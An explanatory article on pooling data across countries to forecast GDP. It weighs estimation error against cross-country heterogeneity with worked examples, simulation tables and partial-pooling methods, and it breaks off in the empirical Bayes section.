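# Pooling data across countries to forecast GDP

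## What it means to pool countries in a forecasting model

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what an economy produces in a given period. Forecasters usually estimate a model of one country's GDP growth on that country's own past data. Pooling countries means estimating one model on data from many countries and using it to forecast each of them. Spanish and German growth then help determine the coefficients used to predict French growth. Economists call data on several countries, each observed over many periods, a panel. The target country is the one whose GDP the forecaster wants to predict.

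Forecasters pool countries because GDP data are scarce. Fen and Undavia (2022) point out in *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data* that statistical offices publish only four GDP figures a year and that quarterly data go back only to the late 1940s, which leaves about 300 observations. Most countries have far fewer. For one of their models, Fen and Undavia had 211 usable quarters of US data and 2,581 from all 50 countries together, so the other 49 contributed fewer than 50 quarters each on average.

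Statistical agencies also revise those observations after publication. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, then raised the figure to 4.3% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The version of the statistics available on a given date is called a data vintage. A test that uses today's vintage gives a model cleaner numbers than any forecaster had at the time.

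### The models

The simplest model in wide use is the autoregression, which predicts growth from its own recent values. With two past quarters it is an AR(2):

$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \phi_2 y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is GDP growth in quarter $t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of it that the past does not predict. The forecaster has to estimate three coefficients, the intercept $c$ and the lag coefficients $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$.

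A vector autoregression, or VAR, extends this to several variables, each of which depends on past values of all of them. With $k$ variables and $p$ past quarters, every equation has $1 + kp$ coefficients. Fen and Undavia use GDP growth, consumption growth and the unemployment rate, so the GDP equation has four coefficients in their VAR(1) and thirteen in their VAR(4). Adding lags therefore makes the estimates less precise, and Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Panel Data Forecasting*, warn that this can make forecasts worse when the series are short. Estimation error is the part of the forecast error that comes from estimating coefficients on limited data.

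Both models are reduced-form, meaning they fit statistical relations between past and future without deriving them from economic behaviour. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model is structural, meaning economists derive its equations from assumptions about households, firms and policymakers. Its coefficients have economic meanings, such as the rate at which capital wears out or the strength of the central bank's response to inflation. The Smets–Wouters model of 2007, a standard example, has more than 45 parameters.

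### Scoring a forecast

A model with enough coefficients can fit the past closely and still forecast badly, so forecasters judge models on data not used to estimate them. They estimate each model on a training period and score it on a later test period. Some models also need a validation period in between, for choices such as when to stop training a neural network. Fen and Undavia's test period runs from the last quarter of 2008 to the first quarter of 2020. They use the five years before that as a validation period for their neural network and as training data for the other models. They re-estimate the standard economic models as the forecast date moves forward, and score every model on the 2020 vintage of the data.

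The horizon is the number of quarters ahead being forecast. To forecast more than one quarter ahead with an AR(2), the forecaster can either feed each forecast back into the model as if it were data or estimate a separate regression of growth $h$ quarters later on what is known today.

If $e_t$ is the actual figure minus the forecast, the mean squared forecast error over $n$ test quarters is

$$\text{MSFE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2$$

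and its square root, the RMSE, is in the same units as growth itself. Lower is better for both. Because of the squaring, one miss of four percentage points weighs as much as sixteen misses of one point, and a single deep recession can decide a comparison.

Two models will almost never have exactly the same RMSE, and some of the gap is luck. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano devised the usual check in 1995. For each test quarter, take the difference between the two models' squared errors, $d_t = e_{A,t}^2 - e_{B,t}^2$. Then divide the average difference by its standard error:

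$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\text{se}(\bar d)}$$

If the models are equally accurate in expectation, this statistic roughly follows a standard normal distribution, and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. At horizons above one quarter, successive errors overlap, so the standard error has to account for the overlap.

The check fails when the test period is short. In *Forecasting Economic and Financial Variables with Global VARs*, Pesaran, Schuermann and Smith (2008) had only eight one-quarter-ahead forecasts per country, so they averaged the differences over countries as well as quarters. They calculated the standard error as if countries were independent, which is doubtful when a shock hits many at once. The panel version that Pick and Timmermann describe first adds up the differences across countries within each quarter, then measures how much that total varies over time, so the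 standard error accounts for correlation between countries.

### One AR(2) for three countries

Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% in the euro area* (2026) lists quarterly growth from the last quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. Germany's figures are 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2%, Spain's 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6%, and France's 0.2, −0.2, 0.0 and −0.1%. An AR(2) needs two earlier quarters for every quarter it fits, so four figures make two rows per country:

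| Country | Quarter | Growth | One quarter earlier | Two quarters earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2026 Q2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Germany | 2026 Q3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Spain | 2026 Q2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Spain | 2026 Q3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| France | 2026 Q2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| France | 2026 Q3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

An own-country model, which is estimated only on the target country's data, is impossible here because two rows cannot determine three coefficients. The whole table has six rows, which is enough, and least squares on all of them gives an intercept of −0.03 and lag coefficients of 0.47 and 0.52.

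To forecast the fourth quarter of 2026, the forecaster combines these shared coefficients with each country's own last two figures. For Germany that is −0.03 + 0.47 × 0.2 + 0.52 × 0.3, or about 0.2%. The same formula gives 0.6% for Spain and −0.1% for France. Under full pooling, all countries share one set of coefficients, but their forecasts differ because each starts from the country's own recent data. The forecaster can therefore use the same coefficients to forecast a country that contributed no rows.

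(Units have to match before anyone stacks anything. The US agency publishes annual rates and Eurostat's figures here are quarterly, so the American 4.3% would enter this table as about 1.1%.)

Six rows are far too few for a serious forecast, but they illustrate a drawback of pooling. Most of the variation in the table is between countries, since Spain grows quickly throughout and France hardly grows at all. Because all three countries share one intercept, only the lag coefficients can keep the Spanish forecast high and the French one low. A lasting difference between countries can therefore appear in the estimates as persistence in growth. In panels of realistic length, giving each country its own intercept, a form of partial pooling, addresses this problem.

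In general notation, let $X_i$ hold country $i$'s predictors, one row per quarter, and let $\hat\beta_i$ be the coefficients from its own-country regression. The fully pooled coefficients are then

$$\tilde\beta = \Big(\sum_i X_i'X_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_i X_i'X_i\,\hat\beta_i$$

which is a weighted average of the own-country ones. The weights grow with the length of a country's record and with the size of its swings. That second property matters in practice. Irish growth over the same four quarters was −3.3, −7.8, 10.2 and 5.5%, in figures that Eurostat flags as experimental. Add Ireland's two rows to the six above and the lag coefficients become −0.59 and −1.34, while the forecast for Spain drops from 0.6% to −0.3%. Nothing about Spain has changed.

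### Foreign predictors, averaged forecasts and regional totals

Foreign data can also enter a forecast as extra predictors. In a regression for US growth, Chinese exports or German business confidence would be new columns, whereas pooling adds new rows. Fen and Undavia describe their method as one that "adds more data, rather than more covariates". Each new column adds a coefficient to estimate from the same few hundred US quarters, which makes the shortage of data worse.

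*Forecasting U.S. Economic Growth in Downturns Using Cross-Country Data* (Lyu, Nie and Yang, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City study, adds foreign data to a dynamic factor model of the US economy. Such a model assumes that a few unobserved common factors drive a large number of economic series. This one is based on the model the New York Fed uses for its nowcast, an estimate of growth for a quarter whose official figure is not yet out. The study adds indicators such as exports, industrial production and consumer confidence to the US series, using a data set that covers 77 countries and about 90% of world GDP. US growth in the model still depends on only two factors, a global one and one for real activity, and the foreign series can improve the estimate of the global factor.

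Adding foreign data improved forecasts of US GDP during the financial crisis. In the third quarter of 2009, US GDP was 3.1% lower than a year before. The model with US data alone forecast a fall of 4.8%, while the model with all the foreign data forecast a fall of 3.7%. For the second quarter, the foreign data cut the error from 0.6 to 0.2 percentage points. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement to growth bottoming out one quarter earlier in the other country groups than in the US, so that foreign data already showed signs of recovery that US data lacked. Most of the improvement came from the other advanced economies' data, and adding Chinese data alone barely changed the forecasts.

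Two quarters of one crisis are thin evidence, and Lyu and colleagues had to use revised data because the original vintages were unavailable. There is more evidence for the finding about normal times. Across all non-recession quarters from 2007 to 2020, the standard deviation of the forecast error was 0.6 points for both the US-only model and each of the five versions with foreign data. Foreign data can change a forecast substantially in a downturn. In August 2020, they raised the forecast for that year's third quarter from an annual rate of 14.9% to 19.1%. None of these results test pooling, because the link from the factors to US growth is still estimated from US growth figures. The sample also starts only in 2000.

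Global VARs use foreign predictors for every country at once. In simplified form, the model for country $i$ is

$$x_{it} = a_i + \Phi_i x_{i,t-1} + \Psi_{i0}x^*_{it} + \Psi_{i1}x^*_{i,t-1} + u_{it}$$

where $x_{it}$ holds domestic variables such as output, inflation and interest rates, and $x^*_{it}$ holds averages of other countries' variables, with weights that reflect trade. Every coefficient carries the subscript $i$, because Pesaran and colleagues estimate each country's model separately. Only afterwards do they link the models and solve for all 134 variables together. Their system covers 33 countries and shares no coefficients between them. It can transmit a US recession to Mexico, but it does nothing to lengthen the Mexican record.

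The foreign variables did not guarantee better forecasts either. In 2004 and 2005, the two main versions of the global VAR had average one-quarter-ahead RMSEs for output of 1.05 and 1.07%, against 1.02% for a plain AR(1). Pesaran and colleagues lowered the RMSE to 0.94% by averaging 190 forecasts, from 19 versions of the model and ten starting dates for the data. The best simple benchmark, a random walk with drift, had an RMSE of 0.99%. It predicts that output will keep growing at its past average rate. The gap between the averaged forecast and this benchmark is only just significant at the 5% level in the panel test, and the standard error used is probably too small.

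Pesaran and colleagues call this averaging "pooling", which is common in the forecasting literature and often causes confusion. Averaging combines finished forecasts, and all 190 of theirs came from models with separate coefficients for each country. Pooling in the sense of shared coefficients happens earlier, when the forecaster estimates the model. The two senses overlap in one case, when a forecaster averages a fully pooled forecast with an own-country forecast for the same target, which is another form of partial pooling.

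Forecasting a regional total differs from stacking countries. Euro-area GDP grew by 0.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Eurostat, while Spain's grew by 0.6% and France's shrank by 0.1%. A model of the euro-area figure has one row per quarter, just like a model of France, because adding the countries together removes their separate rows. Some panels include both individual countries and regional totals. Pesaran and colleagues merge eight euro-area countries into a single economy, which reduces their 33 countries to 26 units. Fen and Undavia's list of countries includes the European Union alongside many of its members, so those members' growth enters the regression twice.

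## Estimation error and differences between countries

A model estimated on one country's short record has imprecise coefficients. A pooled model has precise ones, but they describe a mixture of countries and may fit none of them exactly. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2026), in *Forecasting with panel data*, calculate how much each problem adds to the mean squared forecast error, so that a forecaster can compare the two. (Pesaran also worked on the global VARs.)

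### The two costs

In their model, growth in country $i$ and quarter $t$ is

$$y_{it} = \beta_i'x_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}, \qquad \beta_i = \beta + \eta_i$$

Here $x_{it}$ holds $K$ predictors that the forecaster knows when making the forecast, including a constant for the intercept. Country $i$'s true coefficients are $\beta_i$, the average across countries is $\beta$, and $\eta_i$ is the country's deviation from that average. The shock $\varepsilon_{it}$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$. There are $N$ countries with $T$ quarters each.

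The derivation assumes that each country's coefficients stay the same over time, and that shocks average zero, have a constant variance within a country and do not depend on earlier shocks. The predictors must be stationary, meaning that their averages and variances do not drift, and must vary enough for a regression to separate their effects. They may respond to past shocks, so lagged growth can be one of them, but they must be unrelated to current and future shocks. $T$ must be large enough for the own-country estimates to have a finite variance. A country's deviation $\eta_i$ must be independent of its shocks but may correlate with its predictors. The derivation also assumes that countries are independent of one another, which is plainly false for GDP.

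Start with the own-country forecast. Its error is

$$y_{i,T+1} - \hat\beta_i'x_{i,T+1} = \varepsilon_{i,T+1} - (\hat\beta_i - \beta_i)'x_{i,T+1}$$

Next quarter's shock is unrelated to the mistakes in coefficients estimated on earlier data. The cross term therefore averages zero once the forecaster squares the error, and two parts remain:

$$\text{MSFE}_{\text{own}} = \sigma^2 + \frac{h}{T}$$

The average variance of the shocks, $\sigma^2$, would remain even if the forecaster knew the true coefficients. The estimation cost is $h/T$. (This $h$ has nothing to do with the forecast horizon.) It has a simple form when the predictors are strictly exogenous, meaning unrelated to the shocks of every quarter, including past ones:

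$$h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i^2\, E\big(x_{i,T+1}'Q_{iT}^{-1}x_{i,T+1}\big), \qquad Q_{iT} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t x_{it}x_{it}'$$

The matrix $Q_{iT}$ contains the average squares and cross-products of the predictors. When the predictors include lagged growth, the expression for $h$ is longer, because the shocks that distort the estimates also affect later predictors. In both cases, $h$ does not depend on how much countries differ, because each country's model is estimated only on that country's data.

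The pooled forecast uses the shared coefficients $\tilde\beta$ instead. When the panel contains many independent countries, the estimation noise in $\tilde\beta$ averages out. If the deviations $\eta_i$ are also unrelated to the predictors, $\tilde\beta$ settles at $\beta$ and the forecast error becomes $\varepsilon_{i,T+1} + \eta_i'x_{i,T+1}$. Squaring and averaging gives

$$\text{MSFE}_{\text{pooled}} = \sigma^2 + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i E\big[(\eta_i'x_{i,T+1})^2\big]$$

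The heterogeneity cost $\Delta$ is the mean squared gap between the forecast from a country's own true coefficients and the forecast from the shared ones. The relative change in MSFE from pooling is then

$$\frac{\text{MSFE}_{\text{pooled}} - \text{MSFE}_{\text{own}}}{\text{MSFE}_{\text{own}}} = \frac{\Delta - h/T}{\sigma^2 + h/T}$$

Pooling lowers the error when $\Delta$ is smaller than $h/T$ and raises it when $\Delta$ is larger. The gains and losses are small in percentage terms when most of growth is unpredictable, because $\sigma^2$ is in the denominator.

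More data reduce estimation error but not the differences between countries. Doubling $T$ halves $h/T$ but does not change $\Delta$. Doubling the number of countries improves the estimate of the average coefficients, but France's coefficients remain as far from that average as before. As both $N$ and $T$ grow without limit, the relative change tends to $\Delta/\sigma^2$, which is never negative. So with long enough records, own-country forecasts are on average at least as accurate as pooled ones, however many countries the panel contains.

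A precise estimate of the average coefficient can be misleading about individual countries. *Random Coefficient Panel Data Models* (Hsiao and Pesaran, 2004) derives the variance of a simple average of own-country coefficients. For one coefficient on a standardised predictor, with shock variance 1, this variance is roughly $(\omega^2 + 1/T)/N$, where $\omega$ is the standard deviation of the coefficient across countries, $T$ is the number of quarters and $N$ is the number of countries. With $\omega = 0.2$, 100 quarters and 50 countries, the standard error of the average is about 0.03. The typical country's coefficient still differs from that average by 0.2, however large the panel is.

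### A worked example

Suppose the predictors are strictly exogenous, uncorrelated with each other and standardised to have variance 1, apart from the constant. The shock variance $\sigma^2$ is also 1, there are many countries, and each of the $K$ coefficients varies independently across countries with standard deviation $\omega$. On average $x'x$ equals $K$, so

$$h = K, \qquad \Delta = K\omega^2$$

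The two costs are equal when $K/T = K\omega^2$, which gives a break-even record of

$$T = \frac{1}{\omega^2}$$

With $\omega = 0.05$ and an average coefficient of 0.4, about 95% of countries have coefficients between 0.3 and 0.5 if the differences follow a normal distribution. Break-even is 400 quarters, or a century of data. With $\omega = 0.2$, that range is 0 to 0.8, and break-even falls to 25 quarters.

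The number of coefficients cancels out of the break-even formula, but it still determines how much is at stake. The table below uses three coefficients, as in an AR(2), and thirteen, as in Fen and Undavia's VAR(4), with $T = 100$. (Both models use lagged growth, so the example only approximates them.)

| Coefficients $K$ | Spread $\omega$ | Estimation cost $K/T$ | Heterogeneity cost $K\omega^2$ | Change in MSFE from pooling |
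|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.0075 | −2.2% |
| 13 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.0325 | −8.6% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.12 | +8.7% |
| 13 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.52 | +34.5% |

Pooling reduces estimation error but ignores differences between countries. Going from three to thirteen coefficients makes both this gain and this loss about four times as large. Having many coefficients is therefore not enough reason to pool, because the extra coefficients also give countries more ways to differ.

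Even if all countries had identical coefficients, pooling could remove only the error from estimating them, which at $T = 100$ is 2.9% of the own-country MSFE with three coefficients and 11.5% with thirteen. The possible loss from pooling has no upper limit. With three coefficients, a forecaster who pools while unsure about $\omega$ risks a loss of 9% or more for a gain of at most 3%.

The example assumes that the predictors in each country's sample have exactly the variances and correlations of the underlying process. In real samples they differ, which raises the estimation error to about $K/(T-K-1)$ for normally distributed predictors and moves break-even to $1/\omega^2 + K + 1$ quarters. With $\omega = 0.2$, that is 29 quarters for three coefficients and 39 for thirteen, so larger models do favour pooling a little when records are short. With 100 quarters and thirteen coefficients, the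 correction is modest, changing −8.6% to −10.3% and +34.5% to +32.0%.

### When only some coefficients differ

Countries may share most of the dynamics of growth and differ in one or two respects. If only $m$ of the $K$ coefficients vary, the heterogeneity cost is $m\omega^2$, while own-country estimation still has to estimate all $K$. Break-even becomes

$$T = \frac{K}{m\,\omega^2}$$

In the worst row of the table, with thirteen coefficients and $\omega = 0.2$, all thirteen coefficients differ between countries. Break-even is 25 quarters, and at $T = 100$ pooling raises the MSFE by 34.5%. If only three coefficients differ, break-even rises to 108 quarters and pooling lowers the MSFE by 0.9% at the same $T$. If only one differs, break-even is 325 quarters and pooling lowers the MSFE by 8.0%. Pooling can therefore improve a large model's forecasts even when one coefficient varies a lot, provided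 the others are nearly the same everywhere.

Differences in coefficients can also offset each other. Suppose two predictors have a correlation of 0.9, as the unemployment rates in successive quarters easily could. In some countries, the coefficient on the latest quarter is higher than average and the coefficient on the quarter before is lower by the same amount. If the deviations were independent, these two coefficients would add $2\omega^2$ to $\Delta$. When the deviations offset exactly, they add only $0.2\omega^2$, because the two predictors nearly always move together. Comparing coefficients one by one would make these countries look very different, even though their forecasts would be close.

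### Which countries gain

The formula gives an average over countries, and individual results can differ widely from it. For a single country in the example, the estimation error is $K\sigma_i^2/T_i$, where $T_i$ is the length of its own record. The error from heterogeneity is the sum of its coefficients' squared deviations from the average coefficients. With three coefficients, $\omega = 0.05$ and 100 quarters, a country two standard deviations from the average on every coefficient has a heterogeneity error of $3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.03$. This equals its estimation error, so it gains nothing from a panel that helps most other countries. Pesaran and colleagues found a similar split in US consumer prices, where pooling cut the average MSFE but raised it for more than half of the series.

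Record length matters just as much. By the simple formula, pooling improves the forecast for a typical country with 211 quarters of data, the length of Fen and Undavia's US record, only if $\omega$ is below 0.07. For a typical country with 48 quarters, about the average for their other countries, the limit is 0.14. If $\omega$ is 0.1, pooling would improve forecasts for most of the panel but make the US forecast worse.

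Volatile economies, by contrast, have more to gain from pooling as target countries, even if they distort the shared coefficients as Ireland did. If a country's shocks have twice the usual standard deviation, estimating its own coefficients to the same precision takes four times as many quarters of data, so its break-even record is four times as long.

All of this depends on $\omega$, which the forecaster has to estimate. The spread of the own-country estimates overstates $\omega$, because estimation error makes them differ even when the true coefficients are identical. In the example, estimates from 50 quarters have a variance of $\omega^2 + 1/50$, so a true $\omega$ of 0.05 would produce a spread of 0.15. Hsiao and Pesaran describe the standard correction, which Swamy proposed around 1970. It subtracts the average estimation variance from the variance of the estimates across countries.

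The correction removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. With 50 independent countries and 50 quarters each, the corrected estimate of $\omega^2$ in this case averages 0.0025 and has a standard error of about 0.0045. Two standard errors above 0.0025 corresponds to an $\omega$ of 0.11 and a break-even of 86 quarters. Zero, where pooling is always better, is also well within two standard errors. The forecaster could combine evidence from several coefficients, but only by assuming that they vary equally across countries. This uncertainty is one reason to average the pooled and own-country forecasts, with weights that reflect the estimated error of each, instead of choosing one.

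### Unusual quarters

Both costs depend on the predictors at the time of the forecast. Pick and Timmermann stress that estimation error and coefficient differences do not determine the ranking of forecasts by themselves, because the current predictors multiply both. Take one strictly exogenous predictor plus an intercept, with the predictor $z$ standard deviations from its average. The estimation cost is approximately

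$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+z^2)}{T}$$

and the heterogeneity cost is $\omega_a^2 + \omega_b^2z^2$, where $\omega_a$ and $\omega_b$ are the spreads of the intercept and the slope. At $z = 0$, an error in the slope does no harm. At $z = 3$, as in a deep recession, the estimation cost is ten times as large. If only intercepts differ, unusual quarters are when pooling helps most. If only slopes differ, pooling has no heterogeneity cost in an average quarter, but its cost grows quickly as conditions become unusual.

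Lagged growth complicates this. Pesaran and colleagues simulated panels of 100 units in which the outcome depends on its own previous value and one other predictor, with 10,000 repetitions per setting. Intercepts differed across units in every setting, and slopes differed in some. The coefficient on the previous value ranged over an interval 0.5 wide when slope differences were moderate and 1.0 wide when they were large, in which case the intercepts also varied more. The table gives the change in average MSFE from pooling, for forecasts made when each unit's predictors are at their own averages and when they are one standard deviation away.

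| What differs | Predictors | $T=20$ | $T=50$ | $T=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepts only | At average | −13.6% | −1.5% | +1.0% |
| Intercepts only | One s.d. away | −25.6% | −0.3% | +6.5% |
| Slopes too, moderately | At average | −14.0% | −1.9% | +0.6% |
| Slopes too, moderately | One s.d. away | −13.3% | +16.3% | +24.3% |
| Slopes too, widely | At average | −18.1% | −3.6% | −0.6% |
| Slopes too, widely | One s.d. away | +4.9% | +45.5% | +57.2% |

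Even when units differed greatly, pooling did almost no harm if each unit was at its own average. A likely reason is that lasting differences in growth looked like persistence, as they did in the AR(2) for Germany, Spain and France. A pooled model with too much persistence correctly predicts that a unit at its usual level will stay there, but it predicts too slow a return when the unit is far from that level. A forecaster who tests pooling only on calm years could miss this problem.

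Results with 1,000 units were close to those with 100, as the formula implies, because $N$ matters only until the noise in the shared coefficients is small.

### Why pooled dynamic models are inconsistent

So far the example has assumed that a country's coefficients are unrelated to its predictors, which is almost never true in an autoregression. Pesaran and Smith (1995) showed the consequences in *Estimating Long-Run Relationships from Dynamic Heterogeneous Panels*, which compares four ways of estimating average coefficients: pooling the data, aggregating them, averaging the separate estimates for each group, and running a regression across groups. When the coefficients differ randomly and the model is static, with no lagged outcome, all four are unbiased. When the model is dynamic, pooling and aggregating are inconsistent, so they settle on the wrong values however much data the forecaster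 collects. Pesaran and Smith call the resulting estimates "potentially highly misleading" and illustrate the theory with labour demand in 38 British industries over 30 years.

An AR(1) without an intercept shows how the problem arises. Let half of the countries have a slope of 0.2 and the other half a slope of 0.8, with shocks of variance 1 in both groups. The variance of growth in a country with slope $\beta_i$ is

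$$\text{Var}(y_{it}) = \frac{1}{1-\beta_i^2}$$

This is 1.04 in the low-slope countries and 2.78 in the high-slope ones, where the effects of each shock last longer. Pooled least squares gives more weight to countries with larger swings, so the estimate settles at

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1.04 + 0.8 \times 2.78}{1.04 + 2.78} = 0.64$$

The true average slope is 0.5. Adding more quarters, or more countries in the same proportions, will not correct the estimate, because persistence causes the larger swings. Giving each country its own intercept does not remove the problem either, since the slopes still differ.

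The usual remedy for lagged outcomes in short panels also fails when slopes differ across countries. It models changes in the outcome, using older values as instruments, meaning variables that help predict the latest change but are unrelated to the error. The lecture notes *Heterogeneous Coefficient Dynamic Panels and Instrumental Variable Estimators* explain why this requires equal slopes. A country's slope affects every past value of its outcome, so older values are related to the slope difference that the pooled model leaves in the error. Averaging the own-country estimates avoids the weighting problem and gives a consistent estimate of the average slope as the records get longer, although each own-country estimate has a small bias in short records.

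An inconsistent estimate can still produce better forecasts than a consistent one. In the example with slopes of 0.2 and 0.8, suppose someone tells the forecaster that the true average is 0.5. Using it for every country gives a heterogeneity cost of 0.172. The pooled estimate of 0.64 gives 0.136. Least squares chooses the shared slope that minimises squared errors over the whole panel, and here that slope is not the average one. The general formula for $\Delta$ includes this adjustment:

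$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i E\big[(\eta_i'x_{i,T+1})^2\big] - \bar q'\bar Q^{-1}\bar q$$

Here $\bar q$ is the average of $E(x_{it}x_{it}'\eta_i)$, which measures how strongly coefficients and predictors are related, and $\bar Q$ is the average of $E(x_{it}x_{it}')$. The subtracted term is the improvement from letting the pooled coefficients differ from $\beta$. Pesaran and colleagues show that $\Delta$ still cannot be negative, because it equals the squared error that remains when one shared set of coefficients approximates all the country-specific deviations.

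Forecasts do not improve for every country. Raising the common slope from 0.5 to 0.64 reduces the mean squared forecast error due to slope differences from 0.25 to 0.07 in the high-slope countries, but increases it from 0.09 to 0.20 in the low-slope ones. With 100 quarters of data per country, estimating a separate AR(1) for each country adds only about 0.01 to the mean squared error, so it forecasts much better than either common slope.

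If the slopes are instead 0.45 and 0.55, the pooled estimate converges to 0.503. It is still inconsistent, but $\Delta$ is only 0.003, and own-country estimation would need about 300 quarters to do as well. The consistency of the pooled estimate therefore has little to do with whether a forecaster should use it. For a standardised predictor, a coefficient that is always wrong by 0.05 adds 0.0025 to the MSFE, whereas an own-country coefficient that is right on average but has a standard error of 0.1 adds 0.01.

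The bias worsens as some countries approach a slope of 1, where shocks never die out. Pesaran and colleagues consider an AR(1) with shock variance 1 and slopes spread evenly over an interval 1.0 wide. When the average slope is 0.3, $\Delta$ is 0.117, and their formulas imply a pooled slope of 0.38. When the average is 0.45, so that the most persistent countries have slopes close to 0.95, $\Delta$ is 0.163 and the pooled slope is 0.62. The spread of the slopes is the same in both cases, so the difference would not show up if one measured only $\omega$.

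### Common shocks and the effective number of countries

The formula for the pooled MSFE has no term for estimation error because noise averages out over many independent countries. But GDP growth is not independent across countries. The 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic each hit most countries within a few months, and data from fifty countries in the same recession contain much less information than data from fifty separate recessions.

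To see how much less, consider one slope. Each country contributes to the error in the pooled estimate through the average product of its predictor and its shock. If these contributions have the same variance $v$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two countries, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{v}{N}\big[1 + (N-1)\rho\big]$$

For independent countries it would be $v/N$. The panel is therefore worth

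$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent countries. With $N = 50$ and $\rho = 0.15$, that is $50/8.35$, or about six. Adding countries soon stops helping. Twenty of them are already worth 5.2 independent ones, and no number of additional countries can take the total above $1/\rho$, or 6.7.

A correlation of 0.15 can arise even when economies move together only moderately. If predictors and shocks are independent of each other and average zero, the correlation between two countries' contributions is the correlation of their predictors times the correlation of their shocks, so correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 give 0.15. For the intercept, the predictor is always 1, so the contributions are as correlated as the shocks. If that correlation is 0.3, fifty countries estimate a shared intercept only about as precisely as three countries with uncorrelated shocks would.

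Even when fifty countries are equivalent to only six independent ones, pooling still removes five-sixths of the estimation variance. The pooled forecast's remaining estimation error is about $K/(6T)$, and the break-even sample length falls from 400 quarters to 333 when $\omega = 0.05$, and from 25 to 21 when $\omega = 0.2$. With thirteen coefficients, $\omega = 0.05$ and 100 quarters, the gain from pooling shrinks from 8.6% to 6.7%. Only much stronger dependence between countries would eliminate the gain. At $\rho = 0.5$, fifty countries are equivalent to about two independent ones.

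Common shocks make the evidence about pooling less reliable. If countries are independent, the average squared forecast error across fifty of them in one quarter should be close to its expected value, but a shared recession can push it far from that value. Pesaran and colleagues note that the theory can allow for some dependence if the model includes the common factors behind it, such as a measure of world growth. The countries then only have to be close to independent after accounting for those factors. In simulations that Pick and Timmermann review, Trapani and Urga (2009) examined both dependence between countries and differences in their coefficients. Pooled estimators forecast best when both were low. Bayesian estimators, which pull each country's coefficients towards a common value, did particularly well when dependence was strong.

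## Partial pooling

Forecasters can compromise between a fully pooled model and a separate model for each country. They can share some coefficients across countries and let others differ, pull each country's coefficients part of the way towards a common value, or average the forecasts from the two models.

### Country intercepts with shared slopes

The simplest compromise gives each country its own intercept and all countries the same slopes:

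$$y_{it} = a_i + b'x_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Economists call the intercepts $a_i$ fixed effects. To estimate the model, the forecaster subtracts each country's average from its growth and from its predictors, which removes $a_i$, and runs one regression on the stacked deviations. Each intercept then follows from the country's averages:

$$\hat a_i = \bar y_i - \hat b'\bar x_i$$

Spain can now grow faster than France for decades without the lag coefficients having to explain why.

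The earlier worked example had standardised predictors, a shock variance of 1 and many countries. In that setting, estimating an intercept from one country's data adds $1/T$ to the mean squared forecast error, while sharing it adds $\omega_a^2$, the variance of intercepts across countries. The same comparison applies to each slope. Suppose there are 100 quarters of data, one intercept and twelve slopes, and that the standard deviation across countries is 0.2 for the intercept and 0.05 for each slope. Own-country estimation then adds 0.13 to the error and full pooling adds 0.07. Separate intercepts with shared slopes add 0.04, of which 0.01 comes from estimating the intercept and 0.03 from differences in slopes.

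Pick and Timmermann point out that adding countries does nothing to improve the estimate of $a_i$, so these forecasts can be imprecise when records are short. A random-effects model reduces this problem by treating the intercepts as draws from a common distribution. It moves each country's intercept away from the common one by only a fraction of the country's average residual:

$$\frac{T\omega_a^2}{T\omega_a^2 + \sigma^2}$$

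If intercepts vary across countries with standard deviation $\omega_a = 0.2$ and the error variance is $\sigma^2 = 1$, the weight on a country's own data in estimating its intercept is one half after 25 quarters and 0.8 after 100. The usual version of partial pooling assumes that intercepts are unrelated to the predictors, which is false when lagged growth is one of them.

### The bias from short records

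Lagged growth also causes a problem for fixed effects, even if all countries have identical slopes. Consider an AR(1) with slope $\phi$. A positive shock raises growth in that quarter and in later ones, by $1/(1-\phi)$ in total, so it raises the country's average growth by about $1/[T(1-\phi)]$. Once the forecaster subtracts that average, lagged growth looks low in quarters with positive shocks. The resulting covariance is about $-\sigma^2/[T(1-\phi)]$. Dividing it by the variance of growth, $\sigma^2/(1-\phi^2)$, gives the bias in the slope:

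$$E(\hat\phi) - \phi \approx -\frac{1+\phi}{T}$$

Stephen Nickell analysed this bias in 1981. It shrinks as each country's record gets longer, but adding countries does not reduce it. With $\phi = 0.4$ and 50 quarters of data, the estimate approaches about 0.37 as countries are added.

A slope that is too low by 0.028 hardly affects forecasts. It adds about 0.001 to the MSFE when the shock variance is 1, whereas estimating the slope on one country's 50 quarters adds about 0.02. The own-country estimate is also more biased, with a bias of roughly $-(1+3\phi)/T$, or −0.044 here.

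Halving the record doubles the bias, so a forecaster who still wants to remove it can use the half-panel jackknife. This method estimates the slope on the full record and on each half, then subtracts the average of the two half-record estimates from twice the full-record estimate. If the full record gives 0.372 and the halves average 0.344, the corrected slope is 0.400. The correction does not remove the separate bias from differences in slopes between countries.

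### Empirical Bayes

Empirical Bayes methods extend the random-effects idea to slopes. The forecaster first estimates a separate regression for each country, then pulls each set of coefficients towards the average of all of them. For one coefficient on a standardised predictor,

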